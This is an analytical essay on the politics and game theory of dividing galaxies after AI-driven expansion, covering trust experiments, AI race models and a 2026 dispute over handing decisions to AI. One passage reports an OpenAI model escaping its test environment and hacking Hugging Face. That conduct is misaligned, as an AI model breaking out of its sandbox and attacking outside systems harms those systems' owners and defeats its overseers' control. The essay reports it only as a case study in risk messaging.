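Suppose an official has 70% trust in a visitor, who tells her that countries may be competing for other stars within decades. She had put the chance of that at 5%, so her trust falls to 0.035/(0.035 + 0.15), or 19%. The visitor then warns that AI could soon cause a catastrophe, which she had thought 30% likely. With her original trust, the warning would have raised her estimate to 71%, but now it raises it only to 39%.

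| How likely the official found the space claim | Trust in the visitor after hearing it | Belief in the AI warning after hearing that too |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 71% |
| 30% | 58% | 62% |
| 5% | 19% | 39% |
| 1% | 4% | 32% |

The model exaggerates the damage, because a reliable speaker in it never makes a mistake. Real officials know that a good virologist can have odd opinions about diet. The loss would be large only if the official found the space claim very unlikely, took it as a sincere forecast rather than a remote "what if", and thought it reflected on the visitor's judgement about AI. She would also have to know little else about the visitor, since if she starts with 99% trust, the same 5% claim lowers her final belief in the warning only from 99% to 90%. And she would have to depend on the visitor's word, because the visitor's reputation matters much less if she can read an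 incident report or ask her own experts.

### What AI Futures Project moved out of sight

In the best-documented case of advocates acting on worries about credibility, AI Futures Project kept galaxy auctions out of the main text of *AI 2040* in case policymakers got "weirded out", as Alexander puts it in Astral Codex Ten. The team also dropped "Golden Path", his name for the plan's middle course, and someone warned him not to call the citizen's dividend a universal basic income. He and the team decided not to list him as a co-author, partly so that he could discuss the plan as he liked "with less PR blowback".

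Alexander did this openly. He told his readers where to find the material on galaxies and said he would try to write more about it that week. The move only made a busy official less likely to come across it.

Other parts of the plan may still startle such a reader as much as a galaxy auction would. By the late 2030s only 8% of Americans have jobs, and around 2040 governments give AIs the final say over launching nuclear missiles. But these outcomes follow from decisions about AI that a president might face within a few years. No president will have to allocate galaxies that soon, which was a reason to move the galaxy material even if it carried no risk of ridicule.

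Early coverage of the scenario left out space. Axios' *First look*, written from an advance copy in July 2026, covered the delay to 2040, openness about research, the deal with China and the danger of mass unemployment, but it didn't mention galaxies. Neither did the summary and highlights that Rodriguez and Cox published with their interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. His team evidently didn't apply that principle to galaxies.

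It is hard to tell whether the exception helped. Axios might have ignored the auctions wherever they appeared, and there is no published version with the galaxies left in to compare against.

Some readers thought the plan was too strange. One member of the effective altruism community wondered who it was for, since politicians neither know nor care what an acausal trade is (a bargain between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other's choices). Another replied that politicians' staff probably read such documents, and that the earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had raised its authors' standing and made Senator Bernie Sanders more likely to interview Kokotajlo.

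*AI 2027* was a bold document that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, but it also made forecasts that people could check within a year or two. Alexander credits it with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. A plan for dividing the galaxies offers no forecasts that people could check that soon.

### Forethought's more hopeful reading

Forethought thinks proposals for governing space expansion "could prove popular and effective" if people discussed them seriously. It thinks governments don't discuss them seriously, presumably because they consider very rapid expansion vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years. On this reading, officials have no particular objection to sharing out the stars.

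Disbelief in the premise is a more encouraging diagnosis than ridicule, but in the short run it has much the same effect. An official who thinks the premise has a 1% chance of being true is in the bottom row of the table, where the visitor loses nearly all credibility. The difference matters more later. If disbelief is the whole problem, each visible jump in AI or robotics should make the subject easier to raise, and an advocate could wait for those jumps or begin by explaining how quickly industry might grow. But if officials would find owning a galaxy ridiculous even when they accepted the premise, better evidence about growth wouldn't help much.

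Forethought offers no poll or interviews to support its guess about popularity. Its own suggestions are also much less colourful than an auction. An official would have to believe very little to support a provision on travel beyond the solar system if it were one clause among many in a new space law.

### Experiments on trust after an odd claim

Collins and colleagues tested whether people judge speakers by how surprising their claims are. In one experiment, 131 people rated the reliability of several characters from 0 to 10, read a claim from each character, and then rated them again. Ordinary claims raised the ratings by an average of 0.45 points. Unexpected claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, lowered them by 1.12. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people from an online marketplace for small jobs, unexpected claims lowered the ratings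 by only 0.2 points, which was too uncertain to count as an effect in either direction.

Their last experiment most resembles the case of the official and the visitor. The researchers never mentioned reliability. Some of the 416 participants imagined hearing a nurse tell someone that valium cures coughs, and others imagined him recommending plenty of fluids. The nurse later told both groups that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Those who had heard the valium claim found this second claim less convincing than those who had heard the ordinary advice, by 0.64 points out of 10, or 0.38 standard deviations. The drop was 0.56 points, or 0.32 standard deviations, compared with a third group that had heard no earlier claim, but that comparison was inconclusive by the researchers' own standard.

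So the mechanism probably exists, but a single odd remark did far less harm than the model's worst cases suggest. Talk of dividing galaxies could do more harm than those remarks did, because the "unexpected" claims weren't very outlandish. People in the earlier experiments rated them about 3 and 4 out of 10 on average for how convincing they were, and many officials would surely rate a galaxy auction lower. But it could also do less harm, because participants knew only a name, a job and one remark, while an official can look up a visitor's record. Also, both of the nurse's claims were about medicine, whereas an official may not give much weight to someone's views on space property when judging their grasp of computer security.

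In the same series, some people heard claims from sources they already had reason to distrust, such as a drug addict giving medical advice. Their belief in the claims fell by 0.72 points in one experiment and 1.73 in another. An advocate with a bad enough reputation could therefore make people believe a warning less by repeating it. But these sources came with damning descriptions, and nobody showed that one strange claim can make a respected expert as distrusted as they were.

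Lost trust also seems slow to return. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, showed 1,040 Americans a few stories from an invented news outlet or acquaintance. One fake story after three real ones cut trust by 0.98 points on a seven-point scale, while one real story after three fake ones raised it by only 0.30. The pattern also held for political stories that suited the reader's side, so even sympathetic politicians may not overlook an advocate's blunder.

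The fake stories, however, looked false. One described an Ohio woman who had spent three years eating her husband alive. A proposal about galaxies can't be false in the same way, and an advocate can say openly that it matters only if AI makes settlement possible. If that never happens, the proposal will look like wasted effort, but this won't show that the advocate said anything false.

None of these experiments tested officials or talk of dividing galaxies. Researchers could do so directly and cheaply by giving some congressional staff a briefing on AI safety, giving others the same briefing with an added page about dividing the cosmos, and asking both groups how far they trust the safety advice. They would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust of 0.32 standard deviations. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security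 professionals had 111 respondents in total, so recruiting enough participants might be the hardest part.

### How people respond to the far future

Studies of public messages measure whether people like an argument or find it moving, which is slightly different from whether it makes its advocates less credible. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The reasons it discusses include that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. Talk of dividing galaxies doesn't remind people of death, but the other two problems are probably worse for it.

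Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran three pilot surveys on how people respond to ideas associated with effective altruism. In one, it split about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group rated the names of ideas, another rated descriptions of them, and the third rated both together. Longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, did badly in all three groups, while reducing global catastrophic risks did fairly well. In a survey of about 1,200 British adults, longtermism came last. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70% of people would prefer the next least popular idea, effective giving, to longtermism.

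The description of longtermism mentioned a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". A division of galaxies would cover millions or billions of years, which is unlikely to make it more popular. In the remaining survey, of about 1,400 Americans, protecting possible digital minds also did poorly, though it drew an unusually large share of neutral answers. People may have been more puzzled than hostile, and they could react the same way to dividing galaxies.

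People can dislike an idea without distrusting whoever proposes it. Rethink Priorities itself warns against reading too much into short descriptions and small samples. It also tested whether forecasters could predict its results, and online prediction markets got four of six questions wrong. For example, they expected the British public to prefer effective giving to AI safety. AI Futures Project's guess about policymakers in Washington was an untested prediction of the same kind. It may be right, but people who work on these subjects every day are not obviously good at predicting what will put outsiders off.

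An account of a concrete event can make catastrophic AI risk seem more plausible. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on a dial as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first round relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second round replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Listeners who heard it no longer thought catastrophic risks were implausible scaremongering.

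Engagious recommends starting with harms people already worry about, moving on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then raising catastrophe. It gives no figures for the size of the effect, and the two rounds also differed in other ways. For instance, the second script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the result fits the model well, because the incident gave listeners a reason to believe the warning that didn't depend on who was giving it. Advocates of a division have no such incident. The nearest equivalent might be a factory on the Moon that built most of its own replacement, and by then the first claims might not be far off.

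### Extinction once sounded absurd too

Talk of human extinction from AI has already faced some doubts about its credibility. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people discuss extreme risks in public, recalls that *Nature* told people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought such claims sounded closer to religion than research. By then the question had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November.

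The public was less dismissive than the editors. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a survey described in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with it. Among people who gave reasons for disagreeing, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while others thought there were more pressing problems. By September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people were alarmed to learn that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

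The people who warned early about extinction from AI don't seem to have permanently lost credibility, and some gained a great deal. But this is one idea that eventually caught on, and nobody keeps a list of the strange ideas that discredited their advocates. It also had advantages that a proposal to divide galaxies lacks. Famous scientists endorsed it, AI improved quickly in public view, and anyone could see why extinction would be bad, whereas a voter who accepts every premise about space may still not care who gets a galaxy.

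Advocates can also argue for AI safety without mentioning the far future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that the longtermist argument would justify reducing existential risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing much more than governments do now. A safety campaigner who adds galaxies to a briefing therefore runs some risk of ridicule for an argument he doesn't need. A campaigner for a division can't avoid the subject, although he could start with energy and metals inside the solar system.

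### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

Critics have long complained that talk of existential risk distracts people from harms AI already causes. If they are right, talk about galaxies might distract people even more. Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

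Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms. The only real sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points out of 10. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment.

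This is fairly good evidence that hearing about one AI danger doesn't make ordinary people forget another. It is weaker evidence about credibility, because the headlines imitated the *New York Times* and participants had no campaigner to judge. People can also worry about several dangers at once more easily than a committee with limited time can hold hearings on them all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat chatbots as human, similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

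*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows how many steps it takes to support the complaint that talk of dividing galaxies costs credibility. Critics who say that talk of extinction fuels investment in AI, for example, have to show that the talk came first, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Anyone who blames talk of galaxies for an official's indifference to AI safety has a similar problem, since the official may have been indifferent already or may never have heard the talk.

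### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Questions about who should control the long-run future had reached Washington by the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes AI companies bringing many competing blueprints for superintelligence to the city, and says recent security incidents had turned thought experiments into an urgent policy fight.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside the AI company Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her evidence included conversations with unnamed sources, past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and a slide, several years old and disclosed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied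 that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control and that the company trains its AI not to undermine that control.

Rivals had already been distancing themselves from the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humans, not robots. Mills also reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated with talk of handing over decisions, which they feared was feeding a public backlash. Their concern is similar to the worry that talk of dividing galaxies costs its advocates credibility, but it comes from people who run AI companies.

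Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" without changing their products. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), appeared less than nine hours after her first article. By the next day, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had taken Amodei's side (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) had also noted by then that Amodei's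 post didn't address his earlier remarks.

The two sides didn't disagree very much. Castro points out that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, which is close to Amodei's stated view. But the companies compete for customers and political favour, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before. A subtle question about which decisions people should keep was useful to them mainly for making a rival look dangerous.

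The dispute over Amodei mainly shows how reporters and rivals can use speculative writing. One of the passages held against him came from a 2024 essay in which he imagined an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He offered this as one possibility and suggested that the rules could be derived from human values. Two years later, the passage appeared in a news story about surrendering free will. Nobody in these reports mentioned galaxies, however, and there was no measurement of whether Amodei's warnings about AI lost any force.

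Advocates of a division often write in that style, and hostile readers can still find such passages in a supplement. The separation might even make things worse, because a reporter could describe it as an attempt to hide the plan from Washington and quote Alexander's joke about policymakers as proof. The AI 2040 epilogue would also be easier to attack than Amodei's essay. It specifies who would get what, and critics have already attacked its market in galaxies.

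## Does talk of shares start a race to secure them?

If officials do take the galaxies seriously, they may conclude that their own country should have more of them. Advocates of a division could then start the race they wanted to prevent. The risk depends mostly on what determines the shares, because people have no reason to race for a share their efforts can't change.

### A contest for a prize of 100

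Economists often study rivalries of this kind with a simple contest. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100 to each of them. If one spends x and the other spends y, the one spending x wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected gain after costs is

100 × x/(x + y) − x

Spending one more unit raises the expected prize by 100y/(x + y)², so spending more is worthwhile until that gain falls to 1. Identical rivals spend the same amount, and setting y = x gives 100/(4x) = 1, or x = 25. Each then has an even chance of winning 100 and spends 25, so it nets 25 on average. Neither can do better by changing its spending alone. Against a rival that spends 25, spending 15 would net 22.5 and spending 35 would net 23.3.

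Suppose a treaty guarantees each side 40 and leaves only 20 to be won. By the same calculation, with 20 in place of 100, each side spends 5 and nets 40 + 10 − 5 = 45.

A treaty could instead promise each side galaxies in proportion to its power on, say, 1 January 2040. A country that makes 60% of the total effort then receives 60% of the galaxies for certain, instead of a 60% chance of all of them. A risk-neutral country, which cares only about the average outcome, values these equally, so it again spends 25 and nets 25, and the treaty does nothing to slow the race.

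The treaty helps somewhat more if returns diminish. If value again grows with the square root of resources, half of the endowment is worth 71 instead of 50. Each side now maximises 100√(x/(x + y)) − x. At equal spending, one more unit raises the value of a side's share by 100 × ½ × √2 × 1/(4x). This gain equals the unit spent when x is about 17.7, so each side still spends 71% of what it would with no treaty. Spending would fall to 4.7 if value grew only with the tenth root of resources, which is closer to satiable values.

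| What decides the shares | Spending by each side, linear values | Net gain, linear values | Spending by each side, square-root values | Net gain, square-root values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Power on a set date | 25 | 25 | 17.7 | 53.0 |
| 80% in equal parts, 20% to the winner | 5 | 45 | 3.6 | 66.8 |
| Equal parts, whatever happens | 0 | 50 | 0 | 70.7 |

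The model assumes that the rivals are equally strong, know what the prize is worth, choose their spending at the same time and get nothing else for their money. Real spending on AI and rockets also produces medicines and satellites, so less of it is wasted. But a real contest could be fiercer. If the chance of winning depended on the square of each side's spending, so that a small lead counted for more, each would spend 50 and expect no net gain. Under the original rule, but with five rivals instead of two, each would spend only 16, for a total of 80 of the 100.

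The treaty also does less to reduce spending if the winner might break it. If there is a 50% chance that the winner will honour the 80% guarantee, an average of 60 is still at stake and each side spends 15 instead of 5.

The comparison also assumes that the rivals already know what the prize is worth. If they think it is worth only 10, because nobody has told them that anything beyond Earth matters, they spend 2.5 each. An advocate who convinces them that it is worth 100 raises their spending to 25 each if they expect the winner to take everything, and to 5 each even if they sign the 80% treaty at once. The treaty would have to guarantee at least 90% of the prize to keep spending from rising. This seems to be the strongest reason to think that talk of shares could start a race. It gets weaker as AI and robotics improve, because governments will then notice the prize without advocates.

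A race could start even if nobody talks about shares. Forethought worries that letting whoever grabs space keep it will favour groups with "locust" values, which want only to acquire and consume. The nightwatchman AIs it describes would protect property and enforce rules against racing.

Under the model, shares should be based on something nobody can now change, such as each country's population in 2020. Governments would still argue over the formula, and that argument could become a small contest of its own. Basing shares on each side's odds of winning, as in the 80/20 split, is riskier because each side gains by improving its odds until both have signed and the shares are fixed. A long negotiation could therefore be worse than a short one. Giving every person an equal claim has a similar weakness if people can sell their claims, because the race would then be for the wealth to buy them.

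### When haste risks disaster

So far, the only harm from racing has been wasted effort. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which haste can ruin everyone. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned ability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

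A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows how able any of them is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

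s = μ/(en)

as long as this is below 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). It falls if the teams are less hostile, if there are fewer of them, or if ability matters more than risk-taking. These are the results for μ = 0.5, where a team could gain twice as much by dropping all precautions as the largest possible difference in ability:

| Enmity | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
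|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 80% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 70% |
| 1/4 | 0% | 60% |
| 1/10 | 0% | 0% |

A division could reduce enmity. If two teams care only about galaxies and the winner takes all of them, enmity is 1. Under the treaty that guarantees each side 40 and gives the winner another 20, the loser is two-thirds as well off as the winner, so enmity falls to 1/3 and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 25%. If the value of galaxies to each team grows with the square root of their number, the loser is 82% as well off as the winner, and both teams choose complete safety.

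The same guarantee does much less for five teams. Each is sure of 16% of the prize and the winner gets 36%, so enmity is still about 0.56 and the chance of disaster falls only from 90% to 82%. Removing the danger completely would require guaranteeing about 98% of the prize.

Rivals can also be enemies for reasons other than the division of galaxies. Two governments that have agreed on equal shares might still hate the thought of each other's victory, particularly if one expects the other to do terrible things with its half. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

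### What later models changed

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a promise to share to this model. The winner gives a fixed part of the prize to good causes, which the losers also value to some extent. In one example, enmity is 0.5, μ is 2, and two firms know each other's abilities when they decide how careful to be. Without a pledge, the chance of disaster is about 23%. If both firms pledge the whole prize, neither has a reason to cut corners, and the risk disappears. Both expect to do better with the pledge if they consider the donation at most about 40% as bad as a disaster.

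Bova and colleagues also find that firms often have more reason to make such a pledge late, once they know who is ahead. This seems to contradict the argument that rivals must sign while the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a rival is so close behind that, without a pledge, the leader would accept a 50% chance of disaster. If the leader pledges 62.5% of the prize to causes it values 60% as much as its own use of the money, the rival has less to gain by racing and the leader can choose complete safety. The leader's expected outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.75. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe already would only lose by pledging, so waiting works only if the race stays close and dangerous.

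These results assume that the winner keeps its pledge. Bova and colleagues argue that firms have a strong incentive to find ways to make a pledge binding because they have so much to gain from it. That is true, but the incentive alone doesn't make the pledge binding.

In other models, the rivals react to one another as the race goes on. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, two firms advance their technology until they choose to stop, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as they advance. In one example, which is close to a contest for shares, each firm's profit depends on its own technology and its market share, and a number γ measures how much that share depends on who is ahead. At γ = 0 the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, while at γ = 1 a one-unit lead raises the leader's share from 50% to 73%.

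The firms stop once the gain from going further no longer outweighs the danger. From Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the chance of disaster by the latest point at which they would stop is

1 − exp(−(β + γ/2 − λ₀)/κ)

where β is how fast a firm's prize grows with its own technology, λ₀ is the initial rate of disaster and κ is how fast that rate grows. With the values they use to illustrate the example (β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4), the chance is 22% for a fixed even split. At γ = 1 it is as high as 78%, and it is about 44% even if the firms stop at the earliest point the model allows. The numbers aren't estimates of real AI risk, but they show how much of the danger can come from rivalry over shares. The remaining 22% comes from each firm's appetite for its own profits, which a fixed split would not remove.

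Later work also changes the advice about secrecy. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger is always lowest when no team knows anyone's ability. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 0.5, it rises from 75% to 83% if both teams know both abilities, because knowing that a rival is close behind tempts a team to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are better able to stop together when they can see each other stop. A division would mostly need this second kind of information, since each side has to see that the other is no longer trying to win everything.

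Trust also matters in *Racing to Ruin*, where the firms race until disaster strikes if each thinks its rival is probably a fanatic that will never stop. When trust is intermediate, better monitoring can initially make things worse, because a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops itself.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. The firms race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, and which one the firms follow can depend on what each expects of the other. Public talk about dividing the future could influence the outcome in this middle range, for better or worse. Keeping pace with safety research is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its most advanced systems for a while,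 because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Fear of disaster doesn't slow the race in every model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players keep racing however large the catastrophe might be, because whoever comes first gains a decisive advantage. They choose when to make a costly move they can't undo, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can keep adjusting to each other, which may explain much of the difference. If *Strategic Preemption* is right, stronger warnings won't slow the race, but a guaranteed share might, because it makes coming first less decisive.

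In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Merging firms can therefore reduce the danger, but it also concentrates power, which dividing the future is meant to prevent. Governments might do better to keep the number of AI developers small while giving many more people a claim on the results.

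Being first isn't always an advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, note that firms may delay a launch to learn from a rival's experience. Critics writing in Lawfare reject the idea of an AI race with a finish line, because competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer each other's work. Their argument is a good one for chatbots but less reassuring about space, because a country can't copy a galaxy that a rival already occupies and can defend.

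Haste could make the treaty worse as well as the technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster, which would shorten the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision forced within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Diplomats trying to agree on how to divide the stars before a rival's next AI model arrives might have even less time.

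### Are people already jockeying for position?

AI Futures Project's space governance supplement to *AI 2040* warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the division, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for it instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The critic of the epilogue replies that the epilogue's market in galaxies creates the same incentive. People who think the current ranking is about to become permanent have reason to make reckless bets, cut corners and fight any safety measure that might delay their gains.

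The critic sees some of this already in jokes about escaping the "permanent underclass", meaning people who own too little when AI replaces human labour and can never catch up. The jokes are weak evidence that talk of dividing galaxies changes behaviour, because they are mostly about jobs and money and people were making them before *AI 2040* came out. There also seem to be no surveys showing whether people who expect a permanent ranking take more risks or are more hostile to safety rules.

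The size of the prize can prompt competitive thinking without any talk of shares. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* treats economic power on Earth mainly as a means of winning the next stage of competition, in space. It considers how a country might build industry there slowly and stealthily until it reached a critical mass. The essay is only one person's speculation, but a military planner could easily have the same idea.

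Laboratory experiments provide better data, though about much smaller prizes. In 2020 the economists Timothy Cason, William Masters and Roman Sheremeta reported an experiment that compared a lottery, in which more effort raised the chance of winning the whole prize, with a contest that divided the prize in proportion to effort. In theory both should produce the same effort, as in the first two rows of the contest table for linear values, but participants put more effort into the lottery. Sharing by power may therefore reduce racing slightly more than the simple model predicts, although volunteers competing for small sums are a poor guide to how governments would compete for galaxies.

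The heads of AI companies often say they are racing because their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh also report that Amodei called for slower development in September, and that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. Some critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established firms' profits. But if the leaders are sincere, fear of losing drives part of the race, and a guaranteed share would reduce that fear.

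Threatening to win could push rivals to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too, so racing serves that country's interests less than it appears to. A president who announced that most of the galaxies should be American would probably do more to start a race than a researcher who proposed equal shares. But officials in Beijing might suspect that Washington wanted more than the researcher proposed. Governments have also claimed resources while negotiating over them, as many coastal states did at sea in the 1970s.

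### Removing the motive to fight

Some writers have hoped that a promise to share would stop people from fighting over advanced AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. One of his aims was to give people alive today no motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions. If those instructions drew on everyone's wishes, an American team and a Chinese team that built the AI correctly would launch much the same thing, so neither would need to finish first.

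That would remove the motive to race only for people who expected to like the result. A preacher who suspects that better-informed people would abandon his religion has a strong reason to stop such an AI from being built, or to build a different one first. A division might suit him better, because he could keep his own galaxies whatever everyone else concluded. Both proposals also require rivals to trust whoever builds the AI.

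Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued that abundance favours cooperation. When technology is about to make everyone vastly richer, each side can gain an enormous amount by sharing and only a little more by taking everything, while a fight puts all of those gains at risk.

Suppose, for example, that two rivals have 1 unit of resources each and value every tenfold increase equally, and that new technology is about to multiply the total by a thousand. If they share it, each gets 1,000 units, or three tenfold steps. If one takes everything, it gets 2,000, or 3.3 steps, and the other is left with 1. Fighting is worthwhile only for a rival with more than a 91% chance of winning (3/3.3). The threshold would be 77% if technology multiplied resources by ten, and 95% if it multiplied them by a million.

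Abundance does little to deter rivals from fighting if their values are linear in resources. A rival with a slightly better than even chance of winning would still rather fight than accept an equal split, however rich everyone is about to become.

MacAskill uses the same reasoning in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* to suggest a way to slow the intelligence explosion. The United States would promise to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. In return, China might let the United States develop superintelligence alone, so that the United States could go slowly without fear of being overtaken. The two countries could check compliance by tracking computer chips or AI researchers. MacAskill thinks the United States should also favor the deal, since 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole pie.

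He has other reasons for hope. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten the people in charge of both countries, so they might welcome a slower pace. Each side would also probably find out fairly soon if the other sped up, which makes it easier to reward restraint and punish cheating. The main danger is that the deal would disarm the only rival able to object if the leader later broke its promise. The deal would therefore work better if China kept some means of enforcing it, such as joint control over the supply of chips.

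### Seeking power for one's own values

Some people might race for moral reasons. Suppose a woman believes that the best use of a galaxy is very specific, and that hardly anyone else would agree with her even after long reflection. By her standards the future will be almost worthless unless she controls it, so she may seek as much power as she can get. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* because their view that only a narrow range of futures would be very good seems to lead to it.

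They reply by first supposing that other people's values will never converge with hers. She might have a billionth of the world's power, with the future on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of what it would achieve if she had all of it. An extremely successful career might multiply her power by 100, which would raise that fraction to a millionth. Her life's work would then have improved the future by about a millionth of its potential.

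If a good proportion of humans, aliens and AIs would come to agree on what is best, a future she isn't in charge of becomes worth far more to her. If the chance of survival is 80% and the future would achieve 10% of its potential, she could match the gain from her brilliant career by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that someone who spent a lifetime on the problem could do better than that, so she should mostly act as though values will converge.

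She might object that there is a middle case, in which humans would agree with each other but not with aliens or AIs. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible than many people do. If the best future is a very precise target, shared human preferences are probably too vague to lead everyone to it. Something about the world itself would have to lead people to the same answer, such as much stronger arguments for one moral view, and that would probably lead other kinds of minds to it too.

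This reply is convincing for nearly everyone, but less so for the people most likely to race. If the head of an AI company has a thousandth of the world's power and could double it, the gain in a world without convergence is about one part in a thousand. To match that in a world with convergence, he would have to raise the chance of survival by a percentage point. He might do that by making his company's AI safer, but the choice is much closer than it was for the woman with a billionth of the world's power. He is also more likely than she is to overestimate how much the world needs him in charge.

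The argument for seeking power also works badly as general advice, because people with opposing values can all follow it. In the contest for a prize of 100, each rival spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, the same chance as if neither had spent anything. If haste makes AI more dangerous, they also reduce the chance that there will be a prize.

Fixed shares would weaken the temptation to race, as long as people couldn't enlarge them by buying other people's claims. Even then, ambitious people could compete to write the rules that would apply in every galaxy.

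## What happened when states settled claims to remote resources in advance

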